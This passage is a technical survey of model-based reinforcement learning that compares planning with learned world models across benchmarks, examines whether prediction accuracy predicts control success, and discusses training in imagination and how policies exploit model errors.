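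Training length matters too. Hansen and colleagues designed Newt to learn from demonstrations and then from 100 million steps of its own experience. For the first 12% of that experience, or 12 million steps in a full run, they bias its planner towards the policy it learned from the demonstrations. That phase is longer than the whole 10-million-step comparison. The 50-million-step runs partly address this objection, but they are still half the intended length.

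The transfer scores may also reflect how briefly Newt had trained. In Hansen and colleagues' own test on 20 new tasks, a pretrained Newt scored 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.87 after 100,000 steps. An untrained Newt reached 0.48 in the same number of steps, the same score the pretrained Newt got in Obando-Ceron and colleagues' test. The two tests used different new tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a fully trained Newt might have done much better in the later test.

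Obando-Ceron and colleagues also ran plain TD3, which has no encoder, in four of the domains, giving it the state variables and an encoded instruction directly. It matched or beat Newt in all four, so an agent with neither predictive training nor planning did at least as well as an agent with both. This result is the most difficult to reconcile with the representation argument. Much of MR.Q's lead over Newt may come from something MR.Q shares with TD3, such as how the critic learns, or from Newt's short training.

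MR.Q outperformed TD3 in three of those four domains and equalled it in the other. Its internal features were also more varied. In one domain, describing 95% of their variation took 89 dimensions, compared with 21 for TD3. This supports the claim that prediction improves features, although removing the encoder also changed the size and structure of the network. Fujimoto and colleagues tested the claim more cleanly by keeping the encoders and changing only how they were trained.

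### Switching planning on and off

A more direct test of planning is to add it to an agent or remove it, and leave the rest unchanged. Chang and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 and MR.Q with and without the same three-step MPC procedure on 17 tasks.

Planning helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of the 12 DeepMind Control tasks but on only one of the five Gym tasks. It made MR.Q worse on 16 of those 17 tasks. On the task where a humanoid robot had to stand up, for example, planning raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points out of 1,000 and cut MR.Q's from 868 to 111.

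Chang and colleagues trace the difference to the critic, which learns to evaluate the actions that the policy would take. The planner often chooses other actions, whose values the critic may get badly wrong, and it then favours the ones that the critic overrates. Adding MPC to MR.Q increased this overestimation in nearly every environment. Model accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since MR.Q had the lower prediction error on most tasks.

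Their remedy, MRS.Q, uses ten critics and takes the lowest estimate in both training and planning, so an action gets a high value only if all ten estimates are high. The scores below are relative to TD3 for Gym and out of 1 for DeepMind Control. HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid robot tasks, has its own reward scale.

| Benchmark | MR.Q | MR.Q with MPC | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
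| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Planning alone improved MR.Q on the humanoids with hands, from 0.31 to 0.38. MRS.Q reached 0.58, but the further rise can't all be due to planning, because MRS.Q has more critics and a few other changed settings, and it chooses actions twice as often as MR.Q on these tasks. MRS.Q was also slower, taking 53 hours for a million steps of HalfCheetah, compared with 16 hours for MR.Q with ten critics and no planning.

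Newt had a similar difficulty early in training. Hansen and colleagues found that when it moved from demonstrations to its own experience, planning worked worse than using the pretrained policy directly, because the value function was still inaccurate. They therefore biased the planner towards the policy at first.

Planning can also improve what an agent learns. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) is motivated by a gap in performance between TD-MPC2's policy and its planner. Chang and colleagues describe the method as one of several that train the policy to stay close to the planner's actions. In their tests, the method had the highest average score on DeepMind Control, 0.86, but scored 0.54 on Gym, far below MR.Q's 1.46.

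*Second Thoughts* (2026) reports that planning had a strong effect on three robot tasks that require precise movements. The average score was 0.53 when the agent used the planner 97% of the time. Reducing this to 47% lowered the score to 0.16, and the agent almost never succeeded at two of the tasks. The planner probably also helped the agent find useful experience, so the drop doesn't measure only how well the planner chose actions at the end of training.

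These results make it hard to defend a general claim that planning adds little. The same planner helped one agent and harmed another whose model was about as accurate. Its effect depended heavily on whether the value function was reliable for the actions the planner chose.

### Changing the goal

Supporters of planning can reply that most of these tests use the same tasks the agent trained on. MR.Q's actor learns the actions that earned reward in training. If a user wants the block in the opposite corner, the encoder may still locate the block, but the actor will keep pushing it towards the old outline until it trains on new rewards. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel would need only a new goal image.

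The comparison with Newt doesn't test this advantage, because Newt's planner also depends on rewards from training. It scores plans with reward and value networks that take the instruction as an input, and these can fail on an unfamiliar instruction. In six pushing tasks with new objects, Newt succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the actual object. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the object's name with "cube", a word Newt knew from training, success rose to 21%. (In tasks that involved picking up a new object, the same change lowered success from 10.5% to zero.)

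Planning from goal pictures is limited because latent distance is often a poor guide to distant goals. A policy can also be trained to take the goal as an input. It would not need to search when the goal is like those in its training data, though it might still fail on very different goals.

An agent can also combine the two approaches. *Slot-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that pursues a given goal and starts its search from the actions a learned policy suggests. Planning did little or no better than the policy alone on some tasks, but it helped noticeably on more complex tasks with a simulated robot arm. Fujimoto and colleagues had already suggested that standard benchmarks might be too simple to show a reliable benefit from planning, and pointed to the game of Go as a harder test.

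## Do models that predict better plan better? The measurements

The simplest test is to plan with many models of different accuracy and see whether the more accurate ones produce better plans. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) did this with thousands of models in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They coined the term "objective mismatch" for the problem of training a model for one purpose, here giving recorded transitions a high likelihood, and then using it for another, earning reward.

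"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" trained 1,000 models of a version of CartPole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, and used each for MPC with a cross-entropy search. It compared each model's average reward over ten trials with the likelihood the model gave to several sets of data. On runs by an expert controller, models with a higher likelihood tended to get more reward, though there were many exceptions. On data spread across the whole state space, there was no clear trend. A good controller visits only a small part of that space, so a model can be wrong about the rest with little loss of reward. Grouping the validation data by trajectory, instead of shuffling it, made the relationship somewhat closer.

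Lambert and colleagues also searched for changes to a good CartPole model that would lower reward but not likelihood. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood of the validation data rose slightly. Two models can therefore score equally well on recorded data yet differ greatly in how well they control the system. But this was a deliberate search for a harmful change, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

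They also followed CartPole models through training. Reward peaked long before validation error reached its lowest point, and the error was still falling slowly after 500 epochs (passes through the data).

### Following one model through training

Cheung and He ran a similar test on LeWorldModel. They started from released weights for PushT, TwoRoom and Cube, trained for five more epochs and saved the model after each epoch. They did this three times per task. They tested every PushT checkpoint on 50 start-goal pairs, with three evaluation seeds.

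To compare errors in physical units, they trained a small decoder to read positions and angles from the latent states of real images. They then froze the decoder and applied it to predicted latent states. The results for PushT were:

| Epochs of further training | Change in one-step error | Success, all starts | Success, block starts in a rarely recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
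| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch cut error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 percentage points. After that, error kept falling in all three runs but success stayed about the same. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

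The last column of the table shows that success also stopped improving after one epoch on starts where the block lay in a part of the tabletop that the training data seldom included. Success on these starts began at 80%, so it had room to rise. This makes it less likely that success levelled off elsewhere only because it was already near its maximum.

However, error fell only about a quarter as much between epochs 1 and 5 as it had in the first epoch. If success had kept rising in proportion to the drop in error, it would have gained about one more point, which is too little for this test to detect. Even with fifteen independent data points, the correlation's 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.5, and these points came from only three training runs. The data are therefore nearly as consistent with a steady, modest benefit as with a levelling-off.

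Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found a much larger gap between prediction and control. They trained a recurrent world model, similar to Dreamer's, on 872 human-flown episodes of LunarLander, a simple game in which a craft has to land softly on a pad. They saved a checkpoint every five epochs for 500 epochs and used each one for MPC in 20 episodes. A perfect landing earns a return above 200.

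In the most closely examined run, the return, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints, rose to 153 by epoch 310. It collapsed after epoch 380, while validation loss kept improving. Control collapsed in five of eight repeat runs, each with a different random seed.

With the same seed, data and settings, the average return of the last ten checkpoints was 158 on one graphics card and −32 on another. Smolyanskiy and Shock could not identify what during training caused the difference. Among five runs they compared directly, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return.

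### No offline measure predicted the collapse

An offline measure uses only the model and recorded data, so researchers can compute it without running the agent. Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for one that would predict a collapse. They started with 27 measures, including validation loss, errors over 25-step rollouts and the model's sensitivity to small changes in its latent state. They summarised each in four ways, such as its average over training or its final value, which gave 108 candidates.

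None of the 108 candidates passed a test that accounted for how many there were. The best had a rank correlation of 0.82 with one outcome across 17 runs, but with so many candidates and so few runs, chance could produce a value that high. On 12 new runs, its correlations with the two outcomes were −0.17 and −0.09.

Earlier versions of the same paper reported a successful predictor, the reward observability fraction, which Smolyanskiy and Shock have since withdrawn. It measures how much of the reward prediction depends on features of the latent state that the next observations would reveal. Its correlation with the return was −0.71 in the first run but ranged from −0.55 to 0.79 in other runs. A warning rule based on it caught two collapses in new runs, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

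They also found that the planner's imagined plans strayed no further from the training data in collapsing runs than in healthy ones, although this check started before the craft touched the ground and so couldn't cover the landing. A crash loses 100 points, but all the models they checked predicted a loss of only 7 to 10 when they had to predict a crash in advance. Models in healthy runs made the same error, so it can't by itself explain why other runs collapsed.

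Control never collapsed on Reacher with the same eight seeds. Reacher's reward depends almost entirely on the current observation and action, whereas LunarLander's depends partly on the next observation and on hidden variables in the simulator. This may be why only LunarLander was unstable, but two tasks are too few to tell.

### Near and far goals

Cheung and He's largest reduction in error was in TwoRoom, where five epochs of further training cut one-step error by 93%. The success rate changed by −0.7 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The original model had succeeded in 82% to 88% of episodes, so there was room for a larger gain. Success may not have improved because the original error was already small, at about 10% of the standard deviation of the dot's position before the further training and about 3% after it.

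Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of LeWorldModel on the same task. One was the released model. The other two were Singh's own, trained before and after a correction to how the program processed actions and images. The one-step errors below are relative to assuming that nothing moves, and each success rate comes from the same 50 episodes:

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps later | Goal 100 steps later, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps later, 150 steps allowed |
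|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Models with lower prediction error succeeded more often on near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin on far goals. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models ended farther from the goal, on average, than random actions did.

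Both patterns are less certain than they look. The difference between 84% and 94% is five episodes, which could be chance (p = 0.06). Cheung and He also started from released weights and reduced prediction error by more, but planning did not improve across several training and evaluation seeds. In the far-goal comparison, the early model used one image at a time while the others used three, and it had a different learning rate. Each of Singh's models also came from a single training run, so something other than accuracy may explain the differences.

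The goal cost is a better explanation. Improving the cost alone raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 98%, so the corrected model's predictions were evidently accurate enough to reach them.

The choice of goals had a larger effect than any difference between the models. The released model reached 84% of goals when each goal was the state 25 steps later in a recording. On the same 50 episodes, it reached 8% when each goal was the recorded dot's target, even though the planner had three times as many steps.

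### Errors over whole rollouts

One-step error may be the wrong measure, because a planner relies on whole rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher. They trained each agent on simulator states and on camera images, four times per condition. To measure latent rollout consistency, they gave each model the actions from 1,000 recorded episodes of random movement and compared its predicted latent states with the real ones.

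High reward often went with poor rollouts, especially for TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 trained on images. On CartPole, the reverse also occurred:

| Model and input | Rollout score, 10 steps | Rollout score, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, simulator state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, simulator state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
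| LeWorldModel, one image plus velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With the same input, LeWorldModel predicted far better than TD-MPC2 but earned less than a quarter of the reward. Its planner scored physical states decoded from the predictions instead of using the usual latent distance, so that distance did not cause the failure. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute the failure to the length of the task, because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps and even good predictions over 30 steps are not enough to plan the whole movement. TD-MPC2 can succeed with much shorter rollouts because its value function estimates the reward that comes after them.

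Their test of TD-MPC2 without its reward, value and policy networks, described earlier, supports that explanation. On the two swing-up tasks, planning with the latent dynamics alone worked well when rollouts were accurate. Versions trained on images lost much of their reward, even though the replacement planner tried up to 9,000 action sequences per decision, about three times as many as the original, and planned much further ahead. Some of the loss may have come from the new goal cost, which relied on a decoder trained on random movement. Even so, rollout accuracy mattered a great deal once the agent had no value function or policy.

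These scores came from random actions, which differ from the actions a trained agent would choose. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated the measurement on each agent's own trajectories. The scores were equal or lower in every case except LeWorldModel on Reacher with images, where the score rose from near zero to about 70%. High reward still went with poor rollouts. It also did when they converted the predictions into physical states, which rules out the latent coordinates as the cause. (A check of one TD-MPC2 model on 30 tasks likewise found no correlation between reward and rollout accuracy.)

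### Video that looks good and video that follows the action

Video generators can be used as world models too, and people often judge them by how realistic their videos look. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models help an agent act. In the main set-up, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes several plans. The video model generates what the agent would see under each one, and the agent uses these videos to decide what to do. It then observes the real result and repeats the process.

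The tests covered four tasks. In active recognition, the agent moves around to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. In image-goal navigation, it has to find the place where a picture was taken. It also explores buildings to answer questions about them, and controls a robot arm. In the main comparison, with the vision-language model proposing the plans, the results were:

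| Task | Test size | Without a world model | Best openly available model in this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition | 551 episodes | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| Image-goal navigation | 144 episodes | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Question answering (answer score) | 184 questions | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Robot arm | 200 episodes | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The gain with the robot arm was only four episodes out of 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact and the arm's movement are harder to predict than a change of view. The gain also depended on what proposed the plans. When a weaker robot policy proposed them, a video model raised success from 24% to 44.7%.

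Zhang and colleagues compared the video models' visual quality and controllability on active recognition. They measured visual quality as the average score from two networks trained to match human preferences, and controllability as how closely the predicted view resembled the real view after the same action. Success rose with controllability, but good visual quality did not guarantee it, because an attractive video can still show the robot turning left when the command was to turn right.

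Controllability, measured this way, is a kind of prediction accuracy, so the result gives some support to the idea that accurate models plan better, provided researchers measure accuracy against the action's real effect.

Further training on pairs of actions and observations improved the video models. As the number of examples rose from 400 to 80,000, success in active recognition rose from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD (1.5 billion parameters) and from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1 (14 billion). Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding such data is more effective than switching to a better video generator.

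But the retrained models also took different inputs, with actions replacing text descriptions and a full panorama replacing the front view. With only the front view, SVD went from 57.7% to 57.9% after training on actions, and Wan2.1 went from 58.3% to 62.3%. The benefit of action data is therefore clearer for Wan2.1 than for SVD.

More computing time also helped. When Zhang and colleagues raised the average number of SVD predictions per episode from 3 to 11, success rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. That gain is larger than the one from 200 times as much training data, so comparing two models can easily mislead if one gets more rollouts.

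### Why the results differ

Large improvements to a poor model usually help more than small improvements to a good one. Suppose the block has to stop within 1 cm of its outline. Cutting the model's error from 5 cm to 5 mm would turn many failures into successes, but cutting it from 5 mm to 1 mm would change few outcomes. This may be why success rose only in the first epoch on PushT and not at all in TwoRoom. The added-noise experiment on CartPole also fits this pattern, since making a perfect model much worse clearly lowered reward.

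The length of the prediction matters too. In the CartPole table, TD-MPC2's score with one image fell from 79.5% after 10 steps to 5% after 30, so a model can score well over short predictions and very badly over longer ones. Measuring error over the full planning horizon would avoid this problem, but it wasn't enough on LunarLander. The rollouts and the plans there were both 25 steps long, and the error in total predicted reward kept falling in 10 of 12 new runs, including runs in which control collapsed.

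Human pilots chose the actions in those LunarLander rollouts, so a model with low error on the rollouts could still have large errors on the action sequences a planner picks. Measures computed on the planner's own candidate action sequences, such as the decision-relevant residual, are therefore more promising, though they take more work to obtain.

Further training can also change more than prediction accuracy. Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's predictor further on squared error with its encoder frozen, and its success rate on PushT fell by 6.6 percentage points. Cheung and He trained the whole model further, and the success rate rose by 4.9 points. Both groups began with a model that succeeded about 90% of the time. The kind of training evidently mattered, and neither group could have predicted from prediction error alone whether success would rise or fall.

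Noise explains part of the disagreement. When Cheung and He tested the released Cube model without changing it, success ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the evaluation seed, so two tests of the same model could differ by 26 points. The range was 84% to 96% on PushT and 82% to 88% on TwoRoom.

Some researchers therefore choose models by testing how well they plan. Masip and colleagues compared several ways of training a world model, found that none was best on every benchmark, and chose one for each benchmark by its planning success on held-out episodes. Smolyanskiy and Shock also recommend a small number of closed-loop tests. Planning tests take more resources than computing validation loss, and they are impractical where a failed test could damage a robot.

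### What a fair test has to hold fixed

A fair test compares two models that differ in accuracy but use the same planner, with the same search method, planning horizon, number of candidates and goal cost. Both models should be tested on the same starts and goals, with the same number of steps. A poor goal cost can hide the benefit of better prediction, so the test is worth repeating with a cost that measures real progress.

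The models should also have had the same amount of training on the same data. Cheung and He added a training objective that made the encoder represent physical positions, and error in TwoRoom fell by 92%. But the same amount of ordinary training cut it by 93%, so the new objective didn't cause the improvement.

Measurements of error need checking as carefully as measurements of success. Cheung and He's decoder makes mistakes even on real images, so they subtracted that error to find how much the predictor had added. On Cube, the predictor accounted for only 0.3% of the measured error, so the total was a very poor measure of prediction accuracy.

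Singh found a different fault, in a layer of LeWorldModel that rescales its inputs using averages stored during training. In Singh's models, those averages were out of date. The corrected model had a validation loss of 4.60 with the stored averages and 0.015 with freshly computed ones. In another run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was simply the one whose stored averages were most accurate.

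The LunarLander runs show that testing one trained model is not enough to draw a conclusion. Singh ran into the same problem in a preregistered test of whether goals in the other room are harder to reach. With the early model, success was 39 points higher for goals in the same room, over 110 matched pairs of episodes. With the corrected model, success was 6 points lower for goals in the same room, a difference that could be due to chance.

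Smaller differences in success rate take more episodes to detect. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time and another 94%, about the difference after the first epoch on PushT. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires roughly 700 independent episodes per model. For a rise from 94% to 95%, it requires about 8,000. Testing both models on the same starts and goals can reduce these numbers, because some of the variation between episodes then affects both models equally.

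## Reinforcement learning inside a learned model

MPC plans with its model before every few actions. Training in imagination uses the model earlier, to train a policy, and the agent then acts on the policy alone. The block-pushing robot could practise thousands of pushes inside the model without moving its arm. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) points out that the model's errors then pass into the policy and its value estimates, whereas in planning they affect the choice of the next action. A planner can correct for a bad prediction after a new observation, but a policy that has learned a bad push will repeat it until someone retrains it.

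### How Dreamer trains a policy

Dreamer agents combine a world model with an actor and a critic, which here estimates the value of a latent state. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with three recent versions, whose world models use a recurrent network, a transformer and a state-space model. Training goes as follows:

1. Record real experience and train the world model on it. The model also learns to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.
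2. Encode a stretch of recorded experience into a latent state. This gives the rollout a real starting point.
3. Let the actor choose an action, and let the model predict the next latent state and reward. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Estimate the return from each imagined state.
5. Train the critic to predict those returns, and train the actor to choose actions that lead to higher ones.
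6. Run the improved actor in the environment, add the new experience to the recordings, and start again.

Step 3 has to work without camera images because its events are imagined. According to *DreamTest* (2026), during training one part of Dreamer's recurrent model infers the latent state partly from the current observation, and another learns to predict the same state without that observation. Imagination uses only the second part.

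For step 4, Dreamer uses what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a lambda-return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁],

where V is the critic's estimate and, at the end of the rollout, R is simply V. Suppose a three-step rollout earns no reward, but the critic values the three imagined states at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, because the pusher is getting into position behind the block. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, working backwards gives 0.89, 0.88 and finally 0.86 for the starting state. If the critic had valued that state at 0.65, training would raise its estimate and make the actor more likely to choose the same actions again.

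The number λ sets how much the agent relies on the model. At λ = 0, each estimate uses one predicted step and then the critic. At λ = 1, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout and applies the critic only at the end. In both cases the critic accounts for rewards beyond those steps, as the value function does in TD-MPC2.

### Diamonds from recorded play

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to collect wood, make tools, mine iron and smelt it before searching for diamonds. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find one from scratch without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It learned by playing for 100 million steps.

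*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game. It first learned to predict the video from the actions. It then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace. Finally, with the main network frozen, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts that started from recorded situations. A penalty in this phase kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation.

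They tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. These are the percentages of games in which it obtained each item:

| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
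| With training in imagination | 99.1 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Training in imagination made little difference for early items, which the imitation policy already obtained in most games. It raised the success rate for obtaining an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. Dreamer 4 reached the goal of obtaining diamonds in only seven of 1,000 games.

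The larger gain came before any practice in imagination. Starting the imitating policy from the world model's network, instead of from scratch, raised success with the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. This supports the view that learning to predict helps mainly through the latent states it produces, although the two policies also differed in their data. The world model had trained on all the recordings, while the policy from scratch had trained only on the relevant parts. The policy obtained diamonds only after practice in imagination.

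Hafner and colleagues also tested the model's accuracy by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tried. When they varied the model's design, they scored the generated video but didn't train agents inside the weaker versions, so the results can't show how much of the policy's success came from better prediction. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, which must make crafting harder to practise.

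Later systems apply the method to robots. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes DiWA, which fine-tunes a robot's policy inside a frozen world model learned from undirected play. It also describes World-Gymnast, where reinforcement learning in a video model gave better results than supervised fine-tuning or training in a conventional simulator. Video models are slow because generating each frame can take many passes through the network. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) covers Horizon Imagination, which generates several future frames in parallel to make longer rollouts practical.

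### Wrong states and wrong rewards

A policy in imagination depends on two sets of predictions, the next states and the rewards. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the damage each can do. Let e_s be the largest error in a predicted state and e_r the largest error in a predicted reward. Let L, L_r and L_π limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action change when their inputs change. The error in a policy's estimated return is then at most

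e_r / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)e_s / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL(1 + L_π))).

With γ = 0.9, L = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the state error by about 42. The bound applies only when γL(1 + L_π) is less than 1. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1, the policy's action may change only about 1% as much as the state does, and few useful policies are that unresponsive. Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 small simulated cases. It always held, but it typically overstated the error by a factor of 29 in one set of problems and 286 in the other.

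Random errors in the reward that average to zero (noise) cancel out over enough rollouts, but systematic errors (bias) remain however many rollouts are averaged. A learned reward predictor makes the same error every time it is given the same state, so most of its errors are probably systematic, and training the policy for longer won't remove them.

### How a policy exploits its model

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a hard tap on the block's corner will send it straight to the outline. A policy trained in the model will learn to use that tap, because it earns the reward sooner than a careful push. In the real world, the block spins away. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most predicted reward, and it can't distinguish plans that would really work from plans that succeed only because of the model's errors.

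*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this into a definition. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

So the environment and the model disagree about which of the two is better. The main theorem is that such a pair exists whenever three conditions hold:

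- The set of policies contains an open subset. Around some policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set.
- Neither the environment nor the model gives all the policies the same value.
- The environment and the model don't rank all the policies in the same order.

The last condition doesn't quite assume the conclusion, because two rankings can differ merely by one having a tie where the other has a strict preference. The theorem shows that the differences cannot all be of this harmless kind.

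The proof depends on how the two values change when the policy changes slightly. If their directions of steepest improvement differ at some policy, then some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere in the open subset, then the two rankings must agree everywhere, which the last condition excludes.

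An example with two numbers shows how this works. Say the block starts half the time at the near edge of the table and half the time at the far edge. In each place, one push can bring it home and all the others fail. The good push works 80% of the time from the near edge and 60% from the far edge. A policy that picks the good push with probability x at the near edge and y at the far edge succeeds with probability

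0.4x + 0.3y.

If the model swaps the two success rates, it predicts 0.3x + 0.4y. A policy that is good only at the near edge (x = 1, y = 0) succeeds 40% of the time, and one that is good only at the far edge succeeds 30% of the time. The model predicts 30% for the first and 40% for the second.

### Why most reversed pairs are harmless

In the same example, the best policy is x = y = 1 in both the environment and the model. A robot that trains in this faulty model until it can improve no further will therefore end up with the right policy. The model still ranks some pairs of policies in the wrong order, but the robot won't stop at either policy in such a pair because it can still improve on both.

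Reversals can also be tiny. Suppose the model's only mistake is to put the success rate from the near edge at 79% instead of 80%. The theorem still applies, and reversed pairs still exist. But in the worst of them, the policy that is better in the environment leads by only about 0.002 there and trails by about 0.002 in the model, so choosing the wrong one makes no noticeable difference.

The theorem doesn't establish how large a reversal will be or whether training will encounter one, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to policies within a fixed margin of the best one, because that set also contains an open subset. The dangerous case is a large reversal involving a policy that looks best in the model. Optimisation makes this case more likely than random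 chance would, because it favours policies whose predicted values are too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

### A safe horizon

A more useful question is when large reversals are impossible. Call a reversal larger than ε if each side prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let d be the largest total variation error in the model's transitions, as in the simulation lemma, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

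H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)].

If a reversal is larger than ε, the two preferences add up to more than 2ε. This total equals the sum of the two policies' value errors, so at least one of those errors must be larger than ε. Solving Lobel and Parr's tight version of the lemma for the longest horizon at which no value error can be that large gives H.

When ε = 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√d. An error of d = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 1 + 10 = 11 steps, and an error of d = 0.0001 allows 1 + 100 = 101. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore lengthens the horizon roughly tenfold.

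That relation between accuracy and horizon assumes that the tolerance stays at 1 while the largest possible return grows. A reversal of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return over 11 steps, but only 1% over 101 steps. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest return, the same bound gives H = 1 + 1/(9d), which is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001. Under this standard, reducing the error a hundredfold lengthens the horizon nearly a hundredfold. Which standard makes sense depends on whether a fixed loss is just as serious in a longer task.

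Any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one model with error d. The worst case is a variant of Lobel and Parr's two-state example, in which one action keeps the reward, another risks losing it for good, and the model mixes up the two. Ordinary errors do less harm. In two three-state examples with γ = 0.9 and very inaccurate models, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, below the formula's upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

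The formula is not very useful as a design rule for an agent like Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, so with ε = 1 the formula would require an error below about 0.00001. Dreamer 4 learned useful behaviour even though no model of video could achieve an error that low, since the theorem covers finite environments and total variation counts a nearly correct prediction as completely wrong.

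### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent has estimated its model from data, it can also get better results by planning less far ahead than its task requires. With little data, chance outcomes can look like rules. For example, if a risky push works half the time, an agent that tries it twice has a one in four chance of seeing it work both times, and its model will then predict that the push always works. A planner with a long horizon can build whole strategies on such errors. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting, by analogy with a curve that fits the noise in its data.

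Let h be the task's true effective horizon and k the shorter one used for planning. With rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues' bound on the value lost can be written as

(h − k) + 2k²c, where c = √(log(2|S||A|N/p) / 2n).

Here n is the number of samples of each action in each state, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon k, and p is the probability that the bound fails. The term h − k accounts for the loss from ignoring later rewards. The term 2k²c accounts for the loss from planning with an imperfect model, and it grows with the square of k.

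The bound is lowest at k = 1/(4c), as long as that is below h. Since c shrinks with the square root of n, four times as much data roughly doubles the best horizon. With ten states, two actions, h = 100 and 95% confidence, 30,000 samples of each action in each state give a best horizon of about 20, and 120,000 give about 40. That is far more data than so small a problem should need, so the bound is useful for showing how the best horizon changes with the amount of data, but not for calculating the horizon to use in practice.

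A shorter horizon also leaves fewer policies to choose from, so there are fewer chances for one to look good by accident. When only the immediate reward counts and the rewards are known, there is one best policy whatever the transitions. Arumugam and colleagues estimated that in random ten-state problems the number of possible best policies rises gradually to about 20 at a discount factor of 0.99.

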